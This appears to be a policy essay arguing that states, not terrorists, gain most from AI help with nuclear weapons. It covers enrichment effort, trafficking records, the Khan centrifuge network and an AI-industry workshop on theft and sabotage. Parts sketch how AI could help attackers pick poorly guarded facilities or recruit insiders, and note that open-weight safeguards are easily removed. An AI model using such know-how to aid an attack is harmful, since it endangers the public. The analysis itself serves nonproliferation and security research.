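# AI Assistance with Nuclear Weapons: States Rather than Terrorists as the Main Recipients

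## What does a nuclear weapon require, and which requirements are knowledge?

Some argue that states have more to gain than terrorists from artificial intelligence (AI) assistance with nuclear weapons, though debate often centres on a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. A government with a uranium enrichment plant can make nuclear explosive material and may lack only the practical know-how to turn it into a weapon, whereas a terrorist group without such material cannot use even excellent advice.

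Nuclear weapons draw their energy from a chain reaction, in which the splitting of one atomic nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction explosively. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that aim to detect any diversion of nuclear material.

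### The stages of a weapons programme

A state that wants a usable weapon has to make fissile material, build a device around it, gain confidence that the device works, and put it on an aircraft or missile. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds a military organisation that can guard, move and fire the weapon, and a political strategy to hold the effort together.

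Fissile material is made by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the variant (isotope) that can sustain a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that exploit the slight difference in mass between the two isotopes. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Plutonium forms in a reactor from some of the uranium-238, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants both have civilian uses, and a state can build either openly as part of a nuclear energy programme. Even so, Carlson (2022), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, judged the difficulty of developing them to be a major obstacle to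 the spread of nuclear weapons.

Weaponization covers the design, fabrication, assembly and verification needed to turn fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon. It takes specialised staff and facilities, but they are far less visible than those used for enrichment. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing need large installations or give off detectable emissions, while weaponization can take place in small laboratories scattered around a country.

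A state can prove its weapon design with a hot test, which is a nuclear explosion, or a cold test, which leaves out the fissile material and so produces no nuclear yield. A test is a poor marker of when a state has the bomb, because states have not followed a fixed order of testing and manufacture. South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Soviet and American observers discovered the site in 1977, and South Africa gave up the test under pressure from both powers but then built a handful of weapons. India exploded a device in 1974 but, according to Levite and Dalton, probably did not start manufacturing weapons until some time in the 1980s or early 1990s.

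The last stages matter much more to governments than to terrorists. A government that wants to deter an enemy needs a warhead that fits a delivery vehicle, crews who can handle it safely, and a chain of command that can order its use and prevent its misuse. A group that wanted a single explosion could do without most of this. States therefore have more to learn, which makes the rival view somewhat plausible at first.

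### How much material

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make an explosive device. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

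These numbers are best taken as an administrative convention of about the right size. They are not the minimum for a bomb, though people often read them that way. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that they allow for material lost in processing, and that the IAEA uses them to decide how often inspectors must visit a plant to notice a diversion in time. The US Department of Energy makes other assumptions about the adversary and uses a lower figure for plutonium. If the IAEA lowered its own figures, it would have to inspect more often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money.

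The finished product is small compared with the industry that makes it. The scarce capability is separating the isotopes, which physicists measure as separative work.

### Separative work

Separative work is the effort needed to sort a mixture of isotopes into a richer part and a poorer part. It depends on the concentrations at the start and the end and on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste, but not on the machine.

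Most of the effort of enriching uranium comes before it could fuel a power station, and a count of atoms shows roughly why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach the 5 percent uranium-235 typical of reactor fuel, a plant must remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 140 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235. To go from there to 90 percent, it must remove only about 132 more.

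The count exaggerates a little how much of the work comes early, because separative work measures the effort of sorting, not the number of atoms removed, but the published figures show the same pattern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's explainer *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) says that reaching 5 percent enrichment takes 70 percent of the effort. The physicist Holdren, in his essay *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), calculated 71 percent, taking 93 percent uranium-235 as the end point. By 20 percent enrichment the share is about 90 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. At 60 percent, the highest level Iran had reached before the American strikes of June 2025, Holdren's figure is 97 percent.

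A government that already enriches uranium for reactors is therefore much closer to weapons-grade material than the gap between 5 and 90 percent suggests. But these shares of the enrichment work don't include the years a state may spend getting its first centrifuges to run. If a country buys reactor fuel abroad, someone else has already done most of the work on that uranium, but the country cannot do the rest without its own plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to weapons uranium. That barrier is the plant, and building and running one depends partly on know-how.

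### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on as text, drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or by working beside someone experienced, and that documents do not fully convey. A welding manual, for example, can give the current, the filler metal and the speed of travel, but novices who follow it exactly will still make weak joints until they learn through practice to judge the molten metal by eye and adjust their movements.

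Allison and Herzog describe the tacit part of a nuclear programme as the "how" of design and fabrication. A programme must also make many specialities work together. Levite and Dalton observe that scientists in a first-time programme know its parts intimately but have never put a weapon together, so they may underestimate how difficult the work is and how long it will take. Iraq's nuclear scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible, though Levite and Dalton suspect they did so partly because they wanted his approval.

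Every stage requires both kinds of knowledge, along with materials and equipment. The physics of enrichment is available in any university library, but enrichment also requires uranium, special metals and precision equipment, which suppliers control, and staff who can keep thousands of delicate machines running together. Levite and Dalton single out scaling up from a pilot plant to near-industrial size as challenging, costly and risky. Weaponization requires less equipment, so know-how probably makes up more of what a program lacks at that stage.

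This complicates the contrast between material and knowledge on which the rival view rests. Material and knowledge are separate needs for a terrorist group, which can get fissile material only by theft or purchase because it has no realistic prospect of running an enrichment plant. A state can produce the material itself, but this takes know-how as well as money, equipment and time. A government without fissile material may therefore lack the knowledge to produce it, which is needed at an earlier stage than bomb design.

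### Uplift and the binding constraint

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with an AI model, compared with what it could achieve without it. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any new capability that a model gives a malicious actor. The comparison is essential because a correct answer from a chatbot provides no uplift to someone who would have found it in a textbook the same afternoon. A government's alternatives to the model include its own physicists, its universities and the foreign experts it can hire, so the same answer may help an amateur considerably without helping a government at all. However, a government can act on harder answers than an amateur can.

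Uplift matters little unless it eases the binding constraint, the requirement that currently stops an actor. Suppose, for illustration, that a state needs five years to produce its fissile material and two years for weaponization, and can do both at once. An AI model that halved the weaponization time would not produce a weapon any sooner, because the state would still need five years to make the material. If the state already had the material, the same model would save it a year.

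There is wide agreement that the main constraint on non-state groups is access to nuclear material, which better design advice does not provide. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report that grew out of meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, consider a modern weapon probably beyond such a group, but accept that it might build a crude device using information that is already public. The constraints on states vary. One state may lack a production plant, another may have the plant but lack weaponization experience, and some could build a weapon but prefer not to.

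### Who has nuclear weapons, and who could build them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa is the only other state to have built nuclear weapons, and it dismantled its arsenal.

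A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not chosen to. Levite and Dalton use the term only for capability that accumulates without any weapons purpose. They call a deliberate build-up "hedging", and describe a state as "threshold" if it could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. The broader sense of latency is more useful here because an AI model's answers would help a state equally whatever its original intentions.

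The number of latent states depends on what one counts. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states that have operated enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some time. Ten of these built weapons, and 17 of the other 22 had a weapons programme at some point. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose book on the subject Lodgaard summarises, separated states by how much material they could produce between 1939 and 2012. He found ten that could produce enough for at least one bomb but built none, and thirteen more that got no further than making gram quantities in a laboratory. Some states have since given up the capability.

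Some estimates of how many countries could build nuclear weapons are much larger because they count countries that have the knowledge. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, if they had the fissile material. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) traces how later writers dropped that condition, with Greenpeace eventually claiming that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within months. Academic counts made a similar mistake. One study found 34 capable states in 1982, and an update found 48 in 1992 after its author assumed that every country could buy uranium. A later data set rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006.

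These counts hardly measured know-how, so they are weak evidence that it is much more common than material. Stephen Meyer, whose 1984 book contained the count for 1982, used three years of running a research reactor as a proxy for having nuclear engineers, and the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions as a proxy for having explosives and electronics specialists. Neither proxy measures tacit knowledge of weaponization. If know-how were that much more common than material, the rival view would be hard to defend, because most states would lack material, which advice cannot supply.

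Estimates for particular countries are more informative. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as states that can make fissile material and could build a bomb quickly. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that Japan could have a uranium weapon in six months to a year and a plutonium weapon in up to two years, and that South Korea would need two years or more (Korea Economic Institute, *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*, March 2026). Japan already holds separated plutonium, so most of the time needed for a plutonium weapon would presumably go into weaponization. Holdren reports estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to fabricate weapons once it had the material. These are all outside judgements, and they include time for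 construction and procurement that no adviser could remove. They suggest that better know-how might save months, and at most a year or two, for a technically strong state that already has fissile material.

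## Why does fissile material stop terrorists, and could AI change that?

Unlike a state with an enrichment plant, a terrorist group has no fissile material, and many specialists think advice on bomb design cannot overcome that obstacle. Their argument holds if the group cannot make the material and is unlikely to get it from a state that can.

### How a group could obtain the material

Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call it "virtually inconceivable" that a group could produce highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium on its own. They quote a 1998 US Department of Defense report that attributed 90 percent of the overall difficulty of making a nuclear weapon to producing the material. The report also noted that production took more than 90 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. That project had to invent its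 production methods, so its budget is only a rough guide for later programmes. Whatever the exact share, an enrichment plant or a reactor needs a fixed site, a large staff and years of work, and a terrorist group in hiding cannot count on having any of these.

Terrorists would need to get material that a state has already made. Bunn and Wier think a government is unlikely to hand any over deliberately, because it would risk retaliation if investigators traced the material back to its programme. They worry more about governments that guard their stocks badly. When they wrote, more than 2,300 tons of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium were stored in hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries, under security that they described as ranging from excellent to appalling.

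### The record of theft and trafficking

The best public evidence on how often such material goes missing comes from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states voluntarily report cases of nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Only about 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or material analysis, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

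Few of these incidents have a known link to trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency considers 359 of them connected, or probably connected, with either, and that the intent behind another 1,120 is undetermined. The 359 include scams and frauds, in which the seller may have had nothing dangerous to sell. *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) reports that the agency recorded only six incidents linked to trafficking or malicious use for 2023.

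Few confirmed trafficking cases involve weapons-usable material. For 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) listed 12 confirmed incidents with highly enriched uranium, 2 with plutonium, and 4 with neutron sources containing plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material were of gram quantities, and the last kilogram-sized seizure was in 1994. The agency's *Bulletin* reported that none of the 16 cases the IAEA had confirmed by then involved enough material for even a crude weapon.

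Other counts are higher. An earlier IAEA summary listed 18 incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1993 to 2004 alone, so the agency has presumably reclassified some since. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who studied nuclear smuggling, counted 25, including eight that state officials had publicly confirmed but that were not in the agency's database. They estimated that 39 kilograms had been intercepted since 1992, an average of about 1.6 kilograms per case. Most seizures were tiny, so a few large ones must account for nearly all of the material.

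Seizures, however, cover only the smugglers who were caught. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded, and the IAEA says that an illicit nuclear market is hard to characterise accurately. States also report some cases late, which is largely why the yearly total rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. Some material has also gone missing. Zaitseva and Steinhausler describe a cache of 90 percent enriched uranium that reportedly disappeared from a research facility in Abkhazia, a breakaway province of Georgia, during the fighting there between 1992 and 1997. Nobody had found it when they wrote.

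The evidence about the traffickers is mildly reassuring. Most acted opportunistically, with little planning, money or technical skill, and where investigators could establish a motive, it was mainly profit. But over the past decade states have reported a few operations that looked better organised, run by people with a history of trafficking or other crime. The record supports the view that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain enough material for a bomb, but nobody can derive a reliable probability from it.

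### Whether a group could use the material

Bunn and Wier warn that a capable and well-organised group with enough highly enriched uranium might well be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information, without help from any state. Their argument depends on terrorists having lower requirements than a government, since they might settle for a single device that is unsafe, unreliable and too bulky for anything but a truck or boat.

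They rely mainly on official assessments. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, drawing on classified information, concluded that a small group without access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude device. In November 2001 analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency saw a real possibility that al Qaeda could develop one. Senator Joseph Biden reported asking the three American weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the nuclear material could build a bomb. By his account, the laboratories said yes and then built a device whose other parts were all legal to buy. An experiment in the 1960s, in which young physicists designed a bomb from unclassified sources, supported the same conclusion. Bunn later told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that government studies in several other countries had also found a crude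 terrorist bomb plausible.

Sceptics reply that countries with far greater resources have failed. Karl-Heinz Kamp, whom Bunn and Wier quote, pointed to Iraq, which spent billions and never produced a bomb. Bunn and Wier answer that Iraq spent the money on making fissile material, a step terrorists would have to skip. This answers the Iraqi example well, but it does not show that the remaining work is easy. The laboratories' demonstration is good evidence that the parts for a device are available, but only weak evidence that amateurs could build one, since the builders worked at weapons laboratories. A paper design also leaves out the work of handling stolen material in secret, with no second chance if something goes wrong.

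The record of groups that have tried gives the sceptics more support. Bunn and Wier name al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the two most capable and best-financed groups to have sought nuclear weapons, and they found no sign that either had assembled the capabilities it needed. Al Qaeda reportedly concluded that its attempt to make nerve gas with its own people had wasted effort and money. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two studies of the subject, argues that both studies greatly exaggerate the danger of terrorists building a crude weapon from scratch, though it does not dismiss the danger. Bunn and Wier respond that building such a weapon might need no more people than a single al Qaeda cell and no large fixed facility, and that a group could recruit people with the skills it lacked.

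### What this leaves for AI advice to add

Fissile material remains the binding constraint on terrorists even if a chatbot can teach bomb design. If Bunn and Wier are right that public information is nearly enough for a group that has the material, a model that explains the same information provides little uplift. If the sceptics are right that the work is much harder, good advice could help more, but only for a group that already had the material.

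Some simple arithmetic makes the point more precise. Treat the chance that an actor ends up with a working weapon as the product of two chances:

chance of a weapon = chance of having the material × chance of a working device, given the material

All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The rows with AI design advice change only the chance of a working device, and the row with AI help in theft changes only the chance of having material.

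| Actor | Chance of having material | Chance of a working device, given material | Chance of a weapon | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group, no AI | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | – |
| Terrorist group, AI design advice | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Terrorist group, AI help in theft | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0027 |
| State with material, no AI | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| State with material, AI design advice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

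Design advice doubles the terrorist group's chance of getting a weapon, from 0.0003 to 0.0006. It raises the state's chance by only a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, but that increase is more than 600 times as large as the group's. Even perfect advice could not lift the group's chance above 0.001, which is its chance of obtaining fissile material. Giving the same advice to a hundred such groups would add about 0.03 in total, and Bunn and Wier could name only two groups that had made a serious attempt.

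The comparison depends heavily on how well governments guard their material. If the group's chance of obtaining it were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the same design advice would add 0.03, and the state's increase would be only about seven times as large. The two rows also measure somewhat different dangers, since terrorists who built a device would probably intend to set it off, while a state might keep a weapon for decades without using it.

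Multiplying the two chances in this way also assumes that advice about the device does not affect the chance of getting material, which may be wrong. More sophisticated designs need less material, so better know-how could in principle make a smaller theft sufficient, though the engineering would be harder. A group confident it could build a device might also try harder to find the material. Neither effect seems likely to close a gap of several hundred times, but both mean that design advice helps terrorists slightly more than the table implies.

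The row on theft matters most for the terrorist case. Advice about the device can raise the group's chance from 0.3 to at most 1, a little more than threefold. The chance of having material is so low that it could rise a hundredfold and still be only 0.1. A developer worried about nuclear terrorism therefore has reason to check first whether its models could help someone obtain material.

### AI help with theft and sabotage

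In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought AI and nuclear security experts together to examine this question. Their workshops focused on the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity potentially usable in a nuclear device, and on sabotage of a nuclear facility that causes severe harm to people and the environment. The discussion of theft mainly concerned Category I material, which an international convention on physical protection places under the strictest security. The category starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. These thresholds determine how heavily a state should guard its material. Like the IAEA's significant quantities, they are not the minimum amounts needed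 for a bomb.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) explains that the participants set weapons development aside because progress on it is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information, a problem that a focus on facilities and materials avoids. It concludes that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. According to the Forum, AI is more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create new ones.

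This conclusion is well founded for terrorists, and Bunn and Wier reached it long before AI developers had a stake in the question. It does not apply to states. A government with its own enrichment plant does not need to steal fissile material, and the workshops excluded the stage of the work where such a government might want help. The Forum also describes its analysis as based on preliminary expert discussions, so it does not measure what any model can do.

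Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's account of the meetings, divide an attack on a facility into three stages: choosing a target, planning the attack and acquiring the skills for it, and carrying it out. The experts expected AI to help mostly in the first two stages. Nuclear regulators publish a great deal about civilian facilities in licence applications, environmental reviews and legal proceedings. Until recently, these documents were so numerous and technical that few adversaries could read them all and draw useful conclusions, which gave the facilities some protection. A model that reads quickly and infers what an editor has blacked out could weaken that protection and help an attacker find a poorly defended site.

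Even with AI's help, an attacker would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk facilities. Operators protect these with several independent layers of defence so that no single failure lets an intruder through. Guards, barriers and alarms are meant to detect intruders and delay them until an armed response arrives. AI-written code might help attackers switch off sensors or collect sensitive information, but they would have to remove the material themselves. Some of the experts also doubted that the newest models add much, because earlier software could already sift large amounts of data.

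An insider can avoid many of these defences, and insiders have stolen weapons-usable material before. In 1992, an employee of the Luch research plant at Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over five months (Potter and Sokova, 2002). Such a thief already has access and would gain little from a chatbot, but an outside group has to find and recruit an insider, and AI could plausibly help with that. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how adversaries could combine personal data with automated messages to deceive, pressure or extort large numbers of nuclear personnel at once. They consider traditional protections against insider threats poorly suited to this. They are mainly concerned about the people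 who run nuclear arsenals, but staff at civilian plants leave similar personal data online.

Sabotage is the clearest exception to the argument that fissile material is a chokepoint, because the attacker does not need to obtain any. A saboteur would try to make a nuclear facility release radiation, which could do severe harm without a nuclear explosion, but would still need physical or digital access to the systems that prevent a release. Workshop participants repeatedly compared this danger with attacks on other critical infrastructure, where the same general skills in planning, deception and computer intrusion would be useful. A developer therefore cannot deal with it by blocking a list of nuclear topics, because a model that refused every question about weapon design might still help a saboteur.

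The Forum suggests that stress-testing and strengthening facilities may make more sense than concentrating on AI models. That conclusion is convenient for the Forum, which represents AI developers and funded the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara, who describe their work as independent, also expect most of the burden to fall on the nuclear security community, because facilities differ too much and keep too much secret for a developer to anticipate every attack, and because a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on an open-weight model. They still want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information that operators have withheld, such as a facility's layout.

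### Could AI remove the chokepoint?

All of this assumes that terrorists cannot make their own fissile material. Several experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make secret uranium enrichment easier. The interviewees thought that AI might make tacit knowledge more accessible, help researchers recognise dead ends sooner, or even uncover new methods of enrichment. Enrichment technology has already become cheaper, less energy-intensive and harder to detect. A secret plant can also be far smaller than a commercial one, because fuelling one large power reactor for a year typically takes at least 100,000 units of separative work, many times what a single nuclear explosive requires.

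If that happened, the chance of having material, as given in the table, would no longer be tiny for every group, and advice about the device would matter more. So far, experts have raised this worry in interviews, but nobody has demonstrated it, and the same experts stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Even a small plant needs the same kinds of supplies and staff as a large one, and a place to hide them for a long time. A group that had all of these would already resemble a small state, so any help AI gives with enrichment would probably reach governments well before terrorists.

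## Where have states got stuck in producing fissile material?

If AI help with enrichment would reach governments before terrorists, its value depends on what has held governments back. A government may lack tacit knowledge, or equipment that it can neither make nor buy. It may be unable to organise a large technical project, or its leader may not want the bomb enough to keep the project going. An AI model could help much more with some of these problems than with others. The history of the gas centrifuge is especially useful evidence because the machine spread to several countries with widely varying results. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

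### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and stole its plans for a centrifuge. In 1976 he began centrifuge work at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but soon came into conflict with it, and that July the prime minister gave him control of the enrichment programme. A chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates his laboratory's first working prototypes and Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to 1978.

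Two years was enough for a prototype that enriched a little uranium, but such a prototype is far from a machine that a workshop can make by the thousand. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, explains how the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan took it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing a particular metal or dimension. Without those reasons, engineers cannot easily tell which features they must reproduce exactly and which they can change when a part proves too hard to make.

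The stolen machine was also more complicated than the one Pakistan had planned to build. When the programme switched to Khan's plans, it had to change all its other enrichment plans, which caused delays. Pakistani industry struggled to make the parts, so Khan set up a network of foreign suppliers. His laboratory competed with the atomic energy commission, and hardly anyone supervised him. Pakistan eventually built nuclear weapons, but it took much longer than most of the countries that had done so before it.

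Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran and Libya faced the same problems with the stolen design as Pakistan and had less to work with. According to Montgomery, they received incomplete plans and used or broken parts, without quality control or the tacit knowledge needed to make sense of them. Khan later said that both countries lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

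Iran's engineers recognised the weaknesses of this machine but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) points out that Iran worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 percent. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian weapon by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Some of the delay came from sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, and Montgomery thinks that outside knowledge of Khan's design made sabotage easier. The bad design and the missing know-how delayed Iran by many years, but it still learned to enrich, and by 2025 it was enriching to 60 percent.

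Libya did far worse. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, and it also received blueprints for an explosive device, as Hymans (2013) recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. A review in The New York Review of Books describes the package as a "turn key" facility, supposed to require less special expertise to operate. The Libyans never got it to work. After Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Libya's failure is strong evidence that money, equipment and documents are not enough, though it does not show which of the things Libya lacked mattered most.

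North Korea based its programme on a better design, Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge, and moved quickly to make the parts at home, which it was probably doing by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. Montgomery accepts that the centrifuges have since enlarged North Korea's stockpile.

Western governments knew about much of this trade at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* describes how they long watched and waited, following a trail that went back more than 20 years. By 2000 American and British intelligence agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which led to its interception. Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes then revealed so much about Pakistani help that Pakistan's government had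 to conduct a two-month investigation, according to the Arms Control Association.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of these centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation, because the machines slowed their users down and the parts exposed their programs. The argument is persuasive for Libya and for Pakistan's early years, but less so for Iran, because nobody knows whether Iranian engineers would have built something simpler sooner without Khan. The centrifuges also gave North Korea a second route to fissile material.

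### What engineers have managed without help

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, doubts that the know-how for enrichment is scarce. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s, even without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on previously secret studies by the American and British governments. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research included conversations with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

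Kemp found that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. The centrifuge has hardly changed since then, while most countries' general engineering skills have steadily improved.

He also estimated, according to Montgomery, that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while programmes that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two.

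Pakistan had detailed plans from one of the world's leading enrichment companies, yet took three times as long as teams that started without them. This suggests that documents are not the main thing a programme lacks. A team that designs its own machine knows why each part is designed as it is and can choose parts that its own workshops can make, while a team with someone else's drawings may spend years trying to reproduce features it does not understand. Explicit knowledge that is incomplete or out of date can therefore be worse than none if it draws a programme away from something it could have managed.

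But the same comparison is equally hard to reconcile with the view that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. If ordinary engineers can develop a working centrifuge in about two years without help, they must be able to learn what they need by trial and error in that time. Advice could then save a competent team a year or so on the design, but it could not give the team a capability it would otherwise be unable to develop. The largest saving might come from a good decision early on. Pakistan would apparently have saved about four years by staying with its simpler machine, which is more than perfect advice could save a team that had chosen the simpler machine from the start.

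The four-year figure is rough. Pakistan is a single case, and its machine was both copied and more complicated, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of copying from that of complexity. Some of the countries in Kemp's study, such as Italy and Sweden, also had strong industries of their own. Most importantly, the figures are for designing a machine. Tacit knowledge may matter more in getting thousands of centrifuges to run together than in getting a single machine to work on a test stand.

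Kemp thinks it is still hard for a state to run the research and development programme it needs. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held them back.

### Why programmes slowed down after 1970

The political scientist Jacques Hymans has made the most detailed case that organisation is the problem. He starts from the record of what he calls dedicated projects, which followed a clear decision by a country's leaders to produce a bomb. All seven countries that launched such projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that have launched them since, only three (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) had succeeded when he wrote, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's outcome was still open.

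If scientific knowledge were the binding constraint, later programmes should have been faster, not slower, because most of the first projects' secrets had long since come out and sensitive equipment was on sale on the black market.

Hymans argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into effect too gradually to explain the slowdown. Its inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began, and inspectors had missed Iraq's large secret programme. Wealth does not explain the slowdown either. Hymans calculates that average income per person at the start of a project, in constant 1990 dollars, was $3,773 in countries that succeeded and $5,520 in those that did not.

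His own explanation is management. A weapons project needs many scientists and engineers to cooperate, think creatively and work hard, and he argues that they do so when managers respect their professional judgement. A strong civil service deters politicians from interfering in technical decisions. Where power depends on the ruler personally, a system political scientists call neopatrimonial, interference is easy and officials come to expect it. Staff learn to avoid attention and blame one another, and the ruler's favourites win arguments that experts should have settled. By this account, a ruler who badly wants the bomb is likely to interfere more and so delay it.

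Maoist China looks like a counterexample, since it was poor, isolated and politically chaotic but tested a bomb in 1964, only nine years after starting its project. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put technical expertise above political reliability and finished three years ahead of the original target. In 1966 Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution, during which the country's leading nuclear scientists had to work on pig farms. Hymans thinks that if the project had only kept to its original schedule, China would probably not have had a bomb for at least another decade.

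Foreign help has not usually rescued a badly run programme. Argentine president Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret project and announced in 1951 that it had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had misread his own experiment, and Perón had backed him so completely that he lost the support of Argentina's own physicists. Even competent help may save little time. Soviet assistance led China to plan its first bomb around highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium, but an analysis cited in *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery, 2020) found that China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at about the same time. Montgomery's paper finds few cases in which deliberate transfers of nuclear technology seem to have sped up the recipient's programme.

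Critics accept that management matters but doubt that it explains so much. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a discussion of Hymans's book on the subject, the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann argues that the Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state when it built its bomb, yet its project was the second most efficient in history. The United States ran the fastest project, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thinks Hymans dismissed political will too quickly, since it is hard to explain the speed of the American project without the Second World War.

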